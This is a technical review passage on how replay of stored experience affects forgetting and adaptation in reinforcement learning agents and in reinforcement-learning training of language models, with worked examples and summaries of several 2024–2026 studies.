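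The cart's energy predictor meets these conditions. While it trains on the new ramp trips, suppose it replays only some of its older ones:

| Old trips replayed | Learned load, ramp, cold | Prediction for a flat trip (true value 4) | Prediction for a winter trip (true value 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 6, 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Flat | 4, 6, 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Winter | 3, 6, 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Both | 4, 6, 2 | 4 | 12 |

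Replaying only winter trips corrects their prediction but introduces an error on flat trips. To lower the predicted total for winter trips by 2, gradient descent subtracts 1 from the cold number and 1 from the load number, which was already correct. If flat trips appeared in 100 earlier tasks and winter trips in only one of them, replay raises the average squared error per task from 0.04 to 1. If both kinds appeared in a single earlier task, replay lowers this error from 4 to 1.

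Mahdaviyeh and colleagues proved a worst-case theorem in which forgetting shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ tasks without replay, but stays above a fixed level when the model replays one badly chosen record. They also proved that replaying randomly chosen records can increase expected forgetting for some pairs of tasks.

The angle between the tasks explains the result for random records. After the first task, the remaining parameter error lies in directions that the task's data don't reveal. In the proof there is one such direction. Let $\theta$ be its angle to the set of directions that the second task's data don't reveal. Training on the second task leaves a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the error's length, and the first task's data reveal a fraction $\sin\theta$ of what is left. Forgetting is therefore proportional to

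$$\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta = \tfrac14\sin^2 2\theta$$

Forgetting is zero when the angle is 0° or 90° and highest at 45°. Replayed records reveal more directions during the second task, so they can only increase the angle. Increasing it from 10° to 30° raises forgetting from 0.03 to 0.19, while increasing it from 50° to 70° lowers forgetting from 0.24 to 0.10.

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues proved that in a linear setting with two tasks, replay can't increase forgetting on average if the smallest angle between the tasks' unrevealed directions is at least 45°. Replay is also harmless if there was no forgetting without it, because the replayed records then have no error to correct. Replaying enough records removes all forgetting in this setting. The researchers also found that replay could increase forgetting in neural networks, including on a simple sequence of handwritten-digit tasks. The theorems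 show that replay can increase forgetting, but not how often it does.

### Replaying everything

Forgetting can occur even if a network replays all its past data. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, analysed a two-layer network that learns a series of classification tasks. Each input contains a signal that indicates its class, along with random noise. Whether the network can classify task $k$ after $m$ tasks depends on the total

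$$\sum_{p=1}^{m} \alpha_p^3\,A_{p,k}$$

relative to the noise. Here $\alpha_p$ is the strength of task $p$'s signal and $A_{p,k}$ is its similarity to task $k$'s signal. If the total is high enough, the network retains task $k$, and later tasks can even help it learn a task it failed at first. If the total is too low, the network memorises the noise in individual examples and can lose task $k$ while still training on all its data. In one simulation with weak signals and almost unrelated tasks, the network learned the first task and then forgot it despite full replay. Making the tasks more similar reduced the forgetting.

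The theory also favours learning tasks with strong signals first. If each stage divides its training equally among all the tasks so far, the first of three tasks gets $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \approx 1.83$ stages' worth of training, while the last gets a third of one. Putting a strong signal first therefore gives it more training in which to help related tasks. In simulations, Ding and colleagues report that order mattered little when tasks were nearly unrelated and more when they were similar. However, their text is inconsistent about which plots show which order, so this result is hard to check. An agent can't choose the order in which its environment changes, although engineers can choose the order of its earlier training.

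### Replay in language models

Language models also forget when developers train them further on new text. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) considers a model that mixes an old component with a new one. Under supervised fine-tuning on new data alone, the best fit gives the old component no weight, even if it is correct. Replay can prevent this only if old samples enter the training data. Mixing the old component into the model's output while training only on new data doesn't change the best fit.

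Developers often lack the original training data, but a language model can generate a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a small model four number tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. With ordinary training, the model lost its accuracy on earlier tasks. When they froze a copy of the model before each new task and replayed examples that the copy generated, the forgetting disappeared.

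Marek and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. They compared two ways of using replayed text. One trains the model to predict the next token, or piece of text. The other penalises Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original model's. The penalty nearly eliminated forgetting, both with text the model had generated and with text from another model's training data. But next-token training on the other model's data caused more forgetting than no replay. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn an additional, unfamiliar body of text.

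Replay also helps only when the model has spare capacity. A small model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter couldn't improve its Spanish without losing some of its English, even with the penalty, whereas a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could.

Most developers who use replay fix its share of the training data in advance. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let old and new text compete for places in each batch during continued pretraining, which is further general training on text from a new domain. Their method scores each example by how much higher the current model's loss is than a reference model's:

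$$\text{score} = \text{current loss} - \begin{cases}\text{loss of a specialist in the new domain} & \text{for new text}\\ \text{loss of the original model} & \text{for old text}\end{cases}$$

The model trains on the highest-scoring half of the candidates. At first every old text scores zero, so none are replayed. As the model learns the new domain and forgets parts of the old one, old texts grow to between 19% and 32% of the batch. The replayed texts are concentrated in the kinds the model is forgetting most.

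Thede and colleagues compared Replay on Demand with a fixed replay share of 10% when adapting a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model to legal text. The model learned the legal text equally well with both methods, but with Replay on Demand its loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and its test scores fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. The advantage on tests was smaller for Qwen3.5 models, which replayed Nemotron's data because their own original training data weren't available. When the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model adapted to German, its test scores fell by 6.1 points with Replay on Demand and 3.9 with a fixed share of 32%, although it learned the German text slightly better with Replay on Demand. Replay on Demand also requires a specialist model and an extra scoring pass at every training step.

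Both language-model studies measure forgetting against the original model, which works well if its predictions are still correct. But a model adapting to current law may need to learn a revised statute. As it learns the new wording, its loss on the old wording may rise, and Replay on Demand would replay the old text more often. Prioritised replay has the same problem when outdated experiences have large temporal-difference errors. A penalty on changed predictions would also make the correction harder wherever the replayed text covers the old statute.

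## Would an agent adapt better without stored experience?

An agent that stores no transitions can't replay outdated ones, so soon after a change, all its training data describe the current environment. But without replay, it can't train again on experience that was hard to collect, mix nearly identical transitions with more varied ones, or keep training on data from places it no longer visits.

### Training on fresh batches

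Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used method that works without a replay buffer. It is on-policy, which means that it learns only from data that its current policy, or one very close to it, produced. A typical PPO agent repeats four steps:

1. It acts for 2,048 steps without changing its policy and stores the transitions.
2. It estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than it expected.
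3. It makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions that did better and lowering that of actions that did worse. It stops pushing a probability further once it has moved by about 20%.
4. It discards the batch and starts again.

PPO discards its data because the policy that collected it is out of date, but this also removes data from before the environment changed. If the payoff at bay A falls partway through a batch, the factory cart trains on a mixture of old and new payoffs for that batch only. With a first-in-first-out buffer of one million transitions, the old payoffs take a million steps to clear.

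Without stored experience, an agent needs more new data. If the cart takes one step per second, a million steps is nearly 12 days of driving, and PPO gets only about 490 batches from it. Each batch also covers only what the current policy does. Suppose the cart makes 100 deliveries per batch and chooses bay B once in 1,000 deliveries. About nine in ten batches then contain no delivery to B, so the cart's data is current but includes almost no evidence about B.

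### Learning from each transition once

A streaming agent stores less experience than PPO. It updates its network from each transition as it arrives and then discards the transition. Q-learning with a table of values can work this way, but neural networks usually become unstable when trained this way.

In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) measured how unstable deep reinforcement learning methods are without stored experience. They cut the buffers of the deep Q-network, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) to a single transition and tried 30 settings per method on every task. Across 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, the median scores stayed close to those of a random policy. Small and moderate buffers also gave poor median scores, so an agent can't escape outdated data just by shrinking its buffer.

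Their remedy, Stream-X, starts from an older technique called an eligibility trace, a fading sum of recent gradients:

$$z_t = \gamma\lambda z_{t-1} + g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the current estimate, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. The agent multiplies the whole trace by each temporal-difference error, so one reward also updates the estimates for the steps that led to it. In the earlier three-cell corridor, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the first run sets all three values (0.52, 0.72 and 1) instead of only the last.

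Stream-X adds three changes to make learning stable. It rescales observations and rewards by running estimates of their spread, so that a task with large numbers doesn't produce large updates. It stabilises the network with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer, and by starting with most connections at zero. It also limits how far one transition can move each weight. For each weight, the agent keeps a slowly fading record $m$ of the largest recent update. When a new update $u$ arrives, $m$ becomes either $\beta m$ or $|u|$, whichever is larger, with $\beta$ slightly below 1. The weight then changes by

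$$\alpha \cdot \frac{u}{m + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because $m$ is never smaller than $|u|$, no weight moves by more than the step size $\alpha$.

This protection can slow adaptation. If a change in the environment causes one update ten times the usual size, later updates of ordinary size move the weight only a tenth as far as before. With the researchers' $\beta$ of 0.99995, $m$ takes about 46,000 steps to return to its usual level.

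Elsayed and colleagues scored each method from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best result on that task. On Atari, one Stream-X agent had a median score of 0.975, compared with 0.662 for a deep Q-network with a million-transition buffer. On the control tasks, another Stream-X agent scored 0.519. SAC and PPO with their usual buffers scored higher, and one of them usually had the best result.

How much each change mattered depended on the task. Removing layer normalisation badly hurt a simulated humanoid's performance, and removing the update limit made a four-legged machine's performance collapse. In the driving game Enduro, removing anything except the update limit made little difference.

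Streaming also saves memory. One agent learned to play Pong on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, while storing a million frames would have taken about a gigabyte. But Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, call streaming agents "notoriously sample-inefficient", because a network learns little from value errors alone when it sees data only once. They reduced this inefficiency by also training the network to predict its own later representations of the game. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) notes that robots have learned reaching and simple navigation by streaming, but that four-legged walking and handling objects are harder to learn from scratch.

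### A floor that turns slippery

In a revised version of their paper, Elsayed and colleagues tested adaptation directly. They ran each method 60 times on a simulated four-legged machine, which walked on a floor whose friction switched between 2.0 and 0.02 every two million steps. Each run lasted 20 million steps, so the machine experienced each friction level five times.

The streaming agent, Stream-AC, recovered after every switch. Its return late in each period rose between the first and fifth visits, by about 850 on the high-friction floor and 1,000 on the slippery one. SAC, with a buffer of one million transitions, learned well at first but collapsed after the first switch and never recovered. PPO didn't collapse, but it didn't recover and improve as steadily as Stream-AC.

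Outdated transitions may have caused SAC's initial collapse, but they can't explain why it lasted. One million steps after a switch, SAC's buffer held only data from the current floor, and another million steps remained before the next switch. The researchers also tried buffer sizes from one transition to one million. Some smaller buffers helped in some periods, but none let SAC keep adapting.

Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether Stream-AC did better in this test because it had no buffer or because of its other changes. Running SAC with the same normalisation and update limit would help to separate these effects. The test also kept returning to the same two floors, so Stream-AC could benefit from anything it remembered. An agent with a worn motor wouldn't have that advantage, because the motor doesn't return to its earlier condition.

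### Letting old values fade

Even with an empty buffer, the network's weights still hold outdated values, and Störck and colleagues developed space-sampled value decay to remove them. They assume the agent has a single system that may change at any step without warning. The agent can't collect data from identical copies or return to past conditions. One of their examples is a factory transport system whose independent carts have bearings and rollers that wear at different rates.

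The method picks a state $s$ at random from all possible states, whether or not the agent has visited it, and moves its values towards a baseline $b$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta b \qquad \text{for every action } a$$

Here $\eta$ is the forgetting rate. Ordinary learning corrects the values of places the agent still visits, while the values of other places drift towards $b$. After $\tau$ decay steps with no other update, a fraction $(1-\eta)^\tau$ of the old estimate remains. With $\eta = 0.01$, about 37% remains after 100 steps ($0.99^{100}$). If the agent picks the state less often, the decay takes proportionally longer.

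Let $D$ be the distance between the true best value and the baseline. Let $S$ be the largest error an unchanged estimate could have, which is its original error plus the greatest possible drift, $\Delta\tau$. Störck and colleagues proved that

$$\text{error} \le \big(1-(1-\eta)^\tau\big)\,D + (1-\eta)^\tau S$$

The right side is a weighted average of $D$ and $S$, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the smaller one. The agent should therefore forget completely ($\eta = 1$) if $S$ is larger and forget nothing ($\eta = 0$) if $D$ is larger. An agent rarely knows either number, so in practice it uses a rate in between.

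Minimising the bound doesn't always minimise the error. Suppose the payoff at bay A falls from 4 to 1 in 100 equal steps while the cart is elsewhere, and $b$ is zero. Then $S$ is 3 and $D$ is 1, so the bound is lowest with complete forgetting, which leaves an error of 1. But decay at 0.01 brings the estimate to 1.46, an error of 0.46. The old estimate is too high and the baseline too low, so averaging them cancels part of the error, and the bound doesn't account for this. If the payoff then stayed at 1, the estimate would match it about 138 steps after the fall began, then drop below it.

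Decay can also erase knowledge that is still correct. Bay B still gives a reward of 2, but if the cart has no records of B left to replay, 100 decay steps reduce its estimate for B to 0.73. A cart that has learned that A now gives a reward of 1 would then stay at A. If estimates decayed toward an optimistic baseline of 5 instead, B's estimate would rise to 3.9 and the cart would try B again. The deep Q-network that recovered in Steinparz and colleagues' test needed a separate restart of its exploration to try other actions again.

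Value decay is used alongside replay. In a neural network, it is a second training loss added to the usual loss on stored transitions. Replaying outdated records of A will keep pushing A's estimate back up as long as they remain in the buffer.

### Comparison on six changing tasks

Störck and colleagues added value decay to the deep Q-network or SAC, depending on the task. They compared it with the unmodified agent, PPO and two methods that counteract the effects of earlier training. One periodically resets the network but keeps the buffer. The other penalises weights for moving far from their initial values. The table gives the average return over all of training, from ten runs per method.

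| Task and change | Unmodified | Value decay | Network resets | Penalty towards initial weights | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: pushing force weakens | 98.9 | 394.3 | 213.8 | 108.3 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar: engine weakens | −187.3 | −177.3 | −187.3 | −171.9 | −147.8 |
| InvertedPendulum: cart gets lighter | 945.0 | 984.1 | 911.0 | 901.1 | 860.1 |
| Lunar lander, four actions: target pad switches | −280.6 | 14.3 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 24.1 |
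| Lunar lander, continuous actions: target pad switches | −25.7 | −0.3 | −4.1 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| ChooseBox: rewarded box switches | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

PPO did best on three tasks, which suggests that fresh data can help considerably. But it failed to learn ChooseBox, where the agent must pick up the correct one of two boxes, and its return on InvertedPendulum dropped sharply late in training. Value decay had the best average rank, 2.0 compared with PPO's 2.3, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

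Value decay also improved learning on every task except ChooseBox when the environment stayed the same, so some of its benefit must come from something other than forgetting an old environment. Results from MountainCar suggest that it may also help by limiting overestimates. Every step there gives a reward of −1, so all true values are negative, but the deep Q-network learned large positive ones. Value decay pulls such estimates towards zero, whatever their cause.

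The method must also be able to generate possible states. ChooseBox has only 2,016, and the researchers could produce any of them. For the other tasks, they drew each observed quantity from its allowed range. Sampling states this way gets harder as the number of quantities grows. Dividing each of the lander's eight quantities into ten ranges gives 100 million combinations, many of which the lander may never encounter. For a cart that navigates by camera, random pixels would almost never resemble a factory, and decaying the values of meaningless images might have little effect on the values of real ones.

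### When the network itself stops learning

Slow recovery after a change may come from loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn, rather than from outdated data or values. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in image classification and reinforcement learning. With standard methods, deep networks that kept training on changing data eventually learned no better than a shallow network.

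*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two ways a network can lose its ability to learn from new data. It may fail to fit the new training data, or it may fit them but do badly on inputs it hasn't seen. One suspected cause is that the weights grow. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 1 by 1%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%, so the same learning rate has less effect. Raising the learning rate again can restore some of the lost ability. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) instead attributes the loss to shrinking gradients and to a collapse in the number of independent directions in which training can change the network's outputs.

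Dropping the buffer doesn't prevent loss of plasticity. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied this loss in PPO and found that its extent depends strongly on how widely the policy varies its actions. The loss may explain PPO's weaker recovery on the changing floor, although Elsayed and colleagues say their results don't establish this.

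### Separating the network from its data

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that early training can damage a network even if the environment never changes. They had a SAC agent collect 100 transitions on a four-legged running task, updated it 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new transitions, the agent still hadn't recovered. By then, the original 100 made up about 0.01% of the replay buffer, so the lasting damage was in the network.

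In a second experiment, SAC made nine updates per step and performed poorly. The researchers then gave its buffer to a new, untrained agent with the same settings, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had collected good enough data but couldn't learn from them.

Because of these results, the researchers periodically reset part or all of the network while keeping the buffer. After each reset, performance dropped but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Resets helped most when the agent trained heavily on each transition. With 32 updates per step, they raised SAC's average return over the middle half of results from 301 to 651. With one update per step, the average was 401 with resets and 500 without, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. When the researchers also emptied the buffer at each reset, an agent that learned from images had to learn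 almost from scratch.

Their environments were fixed, so the stored data were still correct. After a change, a new network would learn from whatever the buffer contains. If half of the cart's records of A predate the fall in A's payoff, a reset cart will again learn a value of 2.5 for A and choose it over B.

An experimenter can separate these causes by keeping or replacing the buffer and the network independently just after a change.

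| Buffer | Network | What can still slow recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Outdated records, outdated values, lost plasticity |
| Emptied | Kept | Outdated values, lost plasticity, too little data |
| Kept | Reset | Outdated records |
| Emptied | Reset | Too little data |

Outdated values and lost plasticity are both in the network, so emptying the buffer can't distinguish them. An experimenter could instead train the old network and a new one on the same current transitions. If the old network only has outdated values, it should start with larger errors than the new one but catch up. If it has lost plasticity, it should keep learning more slowly or settle at a larger error.

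Even this comparison leaves out one possible cause, unstable temporal-difference learning. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three control tasks with noise added to its observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, but in the most difficult noisy settings the main problem was this instability, which could also affect a new network.

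SAC may have kept failing on the changing floor because its network lost plasticity, because its value estimates became unstable, or because it walked so badly that even its current data contained little worth learning. Giving its refilled buffer to a new network, as Nikishin and colleagues did on their running task, would test the last explanation. If the new network learned to walk well, the data were good enough and the problem was in the old network.

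## How does replay work in training language models by reinforcement learning?

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning after first training them on large amounts of text. The model writes answers to prompts, and each answer receives a reward. The usual methods train on a batch of answers and then discard it, as PPO does. In 2026 several research groups proposed ways to reuse answers, with different rules for how old an answer may be.

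### Group-relative policy optimisation

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common method for tasks with answers that a program can check, such as maths problems. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, for example eight.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. The trainer computes each answer's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
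4. The trainer makes the tokens of answers with positive advantages more likely and those of answers with negative advantages less likely. It then discards the answers.

If a fraction $p$ of the answers in a group is right, each right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the seven wrong answers has −0.38. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

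Reusing old answers is attractive because generating new ones is slow. Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ReFlow*, note that generation can take around 80% of total training time. Agents that use tools need even more work per answer. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* describes a search agent that writes eight answers to each of 128 prompts, with up to five searches per answer, so one batch can require more than 5,000 searches. Correct answers can also be rare. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a correct answer, and GRPO discards that answer after one use.

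### What goes out of date

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. The rule for getting from one state to the next never changes. If the prompts and the checker also stay fixed, a stored answer remains as correct or incorrect as it was when the model wrote it. The answer can then be stale only because the policy has changed, which the policy ratio can correct in principle.

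In practice the ratio corrects only part of the problem, because answers are long. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and the current model gives each one a probability 1% lower than the old model did. The whole answer is then about 23,000 times less likely, so with the correct weight it would contribute almost nothing. But GRPO trainers commonly apply the ratio to each token separately and clip it, for example to between 0.8 and 1.28. Each ratio here is 0.99, so clipping has no effect and the answer is weighted almost as if the current model had generated it.

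The freshness-aware paper shows that $n$ stored answers, correctly weighted, are worth at most $n e^{-D}$ fresh ones, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current policy from the old one. At $D = 3$, 100 stored answers are worth at most five fresh ones.

The stored advantage also goes out of date. A right answer from a group with one success in eight has a stored advantage of 2.65. If the model now solves that problem six times in eight, the same answer should have an advantage of only 0.58. The trainer can't recompute the advantage without generating a new group, and the importance ratio doesn't correct the stored value.

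Environment staleness occurs when the source of rewards changes or tools start to behave differently. If developers retrain a reward model, they can use it to rescore stored answers, just as the factory could recompute rewards after its energy charge rose. Rescoring isn't enough if a website changes, because a search agent's record includes the pages it read, and everything it wrote afterwards depended on them. The agent has to search again.

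### Discarding answers after ten steps

In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) delete every stored answer older than ten training steps. Each batch contains all the usable fresh answers plus half as many stored ones. They sample stored answers with probability proportional to $\sqrt{|A_i|}$, where $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. This favours rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones.

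The experiments used three sizes of Qwen3, trained on maths problems and tested on five sets of competition-style problems, with three runs per condition. In the table, the first figure is average accuracy and the second is the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in 8 or 16 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | No replay | Uniform replay | Yoo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
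| 0.6 billion | 11.2 / 21.3 | 11.3 / 21.3 | 11.8 / 22.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 15.9 / 27.9 | 15.8 / 27.4 | 16.5 / 30.3 |
| 4 billion | 27.8 / 42.0 | 26.9 / 43.3 | 29.4 / 48.9 |

For the largest model, the gain of 1.7 points in average accuracy is smaller than the 2.3-point standard deviation between runs. The gain in the number of problems solved at least once is clearer. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model and smaller batches showed no gain in average accuracy.

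Uniform replay had the same ten-step limit, but it drew whole batches from one pool of fresh and stored answers. An age limit alone doesn't keep a batch mostly fresh, because with ten steps of stored answers in the pool, only about one answer in eleven would be fresh, compared with two in three under the other rule.

Single runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter model help separate the effect of replay from that of selection. Adding randomly chosen stored answers to a full fresh batch raised average accuracy from 15.8 to 16.2 and the share of problems solved at least once from 27.6% to 29.0%. Choosing the stored answers by advantage instead raised these figures to 16.6 and 32.4%. Most of the gain in problems solved at least once therefore came from selecting answers rather than from reusing them.

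Yoo and colleagues also varied the age limit. With a limit of one step, the model's average accuracy was nearly the same as with ten, but it solved a smaller share of problems at least once (29.6%). With a limit of 30 steps, this share fell to 27.3%, slightly lower than without replay, and with 60 steps both measures were lower than without replay. Even at 60 steps, the trainer clipped fewer than 1% of the ratios for stored answers, so clipping each token did little to limit the influence of old answers, as in the 1,000-token example.

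Replay also adds training work. At equal numbers of trained tokens, replay runs of the 4-billion-parameter model still led by 0.75 points in average accuracy on four of the test sets, after seeing 86% as many prompts. The experiments did not test whether generating more answers and keeping only the informative ones would work as well with the same total computation.

### Letting priority fade with age

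The freshness-aware method, FreshPER, lowers an answer's priority gradually:

$$p_i = (|r_i| + \epsilon)\, e^{-\Delta_i/\tau}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the answer's age in training steps and $\tau$ is usually 500. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a large reward can't keep an answer's priority high forever, whereas a large error could in GB-DQN. After training on each fresh batch, the model trains on two batches of stored answers.

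The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives each method's best score during training. Standard prioritised replay uses the same formula without the age factor.

| Task | No replay | Standard prioritised replay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME maths competition | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle: simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
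| Sokoban: hard | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| FrozenLake, crossing a slippery grid: text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake: images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry questions with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

The last two columns give the clearest comparison because they differ in the age factor, which seems to matter a great deal on some tasks. The comparison with no replay is less clean because the replay runs made extra updates. For the smallest models and AIME, they also used tighter clipping and dropped a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model. The search runs don't appear to have used those changed settings, but they still made the extra updates. Replay didn't help on grade-school maths, where the model started above 93%, or on a simple navigation task, where it caused temporary drops in performance.

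The best rate of fading depended on the task. On simple Sokoban, the best score was 2.30 with $\tau = 500$, 1.50 with $\tau = 1{,}000$ and −0.90 with $\tau = 1{,}500$, about as bad as with no fading. On text FrozenLake, the score was 0.336 with $\tau = 1{,}000$, 0.328 with $\tau = 1{,}500$ and 0.266 with $\tau = 500$. The paper reports that all three settings beat training without replay, but 0.266 is below the 0.297 that its main results give for training without replay.

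The fading can also be weak. One FrozenLake run lasted at least 390 steps, and if ages use the same count, its oldest answers still had 46% of their original priority. $\tau$ is therefore hard to interpret as the age at which answers stop being useful.

### Keeping hard prompts and answering them again

A trainer can also store a prompt and ask the current model for new answers. The new answers have no policy staleness, but the trainer has to pay for generating them. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Buffer Matters*, combine this with ordinary replay in a method called BAPO. Each batch draws on three sources:

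- fresh answers, except from groups that were all right or all wrong
- new answers to stored prompts that the model previously failed, if it now does better on them
- stored answers from the latest three steps to prompts of suitable difficulty, which fill any remaining space

On five maths benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 56.0% when trained with BAPO and 51.6% with GRPO. DAPO, which replaces uninformative groups by generating more answers, reached 54.2% but needed about 2.6 times as many generations as BAPO. RePO, an earlier replay method, scored 50.5%, below GRPO with the same number of generations.

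Wan and colleagues removed each kind of old material in turn on two other tasks, a number puzzle and geometry questions with diagrams.

| Method | Number puzzle | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.4 | 39.8 |
| BAPO | 60.3 | 43.2 |
| BAPO without stored prompts | 47.8 | 33.8 |
| BAPO without stored answers | 51.6 | 36.0 |

Without the stored prompts, BAPO did worse than GRPO on both tasks, even though its stored answers were at most three steps old. The stored answers did help when the trainer also used stored prompts. They may have done so by filling batches that would otherwise be small, but the comparison can't confirm this. DAPO came within about two points of BAPO on both tasks, so much of BAPO's lead over GRPO may come from finding informative prompts rather than reusing answers.

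### Answers that are old before their first use

Answers can be stale even without replay. In synchronous training, the trainer waits until the model has finished a whole batch, so one long answer can leave many processors idle. Asynchronous training runs generation and training at the same time on separate processors. The trainer may then update the model several times while an answer is still unfinished or waiting in a queue.

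Allowing more staleness saves time. In *RLAX* (2025), raising the maximum age of the answers the trainer would accept from 16 to 32 model versions cut the average step from 75 to 45 seconds, and the reward rose faster per hour. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also lets generation run ahead of training, with an optional limit on staleness. It reports that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights, so even a new answer may not have a ratio of exactly 1.

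*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer's average lag into the lag that builds up during generation and the lag from waiting afterwards. Suppose the model writes half of an answer's tokens at version 10 and half at version 12, and the trainer uses the answer at version 15. The average lag is 4 versions, of which 1 comes from generation and 3 from waiting.

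Their method, PACE, rejects surplus answers. If 150 finished answers are waiting and the target is 100, it aims to reject a third of them, starting with those that have the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{waiting lag} + F \times \text{generation lag}$$

The factor $F$ lies between 0 and 1 and is small if the model's probabilities for the text already written have changed little. Without it, the rule would tend to reject long answers, which often come from the hardest problems.

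An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 41.3% on six maths benchmarks with PACE, 36.3% with unfiltered asynchronous training and 41.1% with synchronous training. For a 4-billion-parameter model that could run code while solving problems, the averages were 47.9% with PACE, 29.2% with unfiltered asynchronous training and 45.1% with synchronous training. Each accuracy figure comes from the best evaluation in the first 300 steps. In a timing test, an update took 28 seconds with PACE, 26 with unfiltered asynchronous training and 97 with synchronous training.

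Li and colleagues also tested a version that rejected the same fraction of answers but ignored waiting lag when choosing which to reject. It scored 36.2% in the first test, no better than unfiltered training, and 44.2% in the second, a large gain. Reducing the queue was therefore enough to improve the score only in the second test.

### Combining replay with asynchronous training

ReFlow adds replay to an asynchronous system. If too few new answers are ready, the trainer fills as much as half of the batch with answers it has already used. Each replayed answer gets half the usual weight, and none may be more than one model version old. When replayed answers make up half of the batch, they carry a third of the total weight in the update ($0.5 \times 0.5 \div 0.75$).

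Tian and colleagues justify this with a balance between noise and bias, much like the choice of a window length. Let $v_F$ and $v_R$ be the variances of the updates that fresh and replayed answers suggest, $b$ a limit on the bias from replay, and $a$ the share of the update that comes from replay. The expected squared error is at most

$$(1-a)^2 v_F + a^2(v_R + b^2)$$

With $v_F = v_R = 1$ and $b^2 = 2$, the best share of replay is a quarter, which lowers this limit from 1 to 0.75. A small amount of replay always helps in this calculation, which assumes that fresh answers give an unbiased update and that the errors from the two sources are uncorrelated. The second assumption is doubtful because the model has already trained on the replayed answers, so they offer less new information.

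On Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, ReFlow processed 1.07 to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as the competing systems, with similar final rewards. This measure counts a replayed token again each time the trainer uses it, so filling half of every batch with old answers could double the figure even if generation were no faster. Reward over time is a better measure, and ReFlow also reached comparable rewards sooner on maths and coding tasks.

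Replay's own contribution is unclear, because ReFlow also moves processors between generation and training and schedules requests differently. Simply reusing a fixed share of answers from the previous step slowed learning and lowered final performance.

### How old is too old?

| Source | Age of the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Up to 1 version | Similar final reward to other systems |
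| Wan and colleagues | Generating model updated every 5 steps, no replay | Same maths score as GRPO |
| Li and colleagues | Up to 8 updates, no replay | Slower early learning |
| Yoo and colleagues | Up to 10, 30 or 60 steps | Best at 10, no clear benefit at 30, harm at 60 |
| *RLAX* | Up to 32 versions, no replay | No slowing per step in the main experiments |

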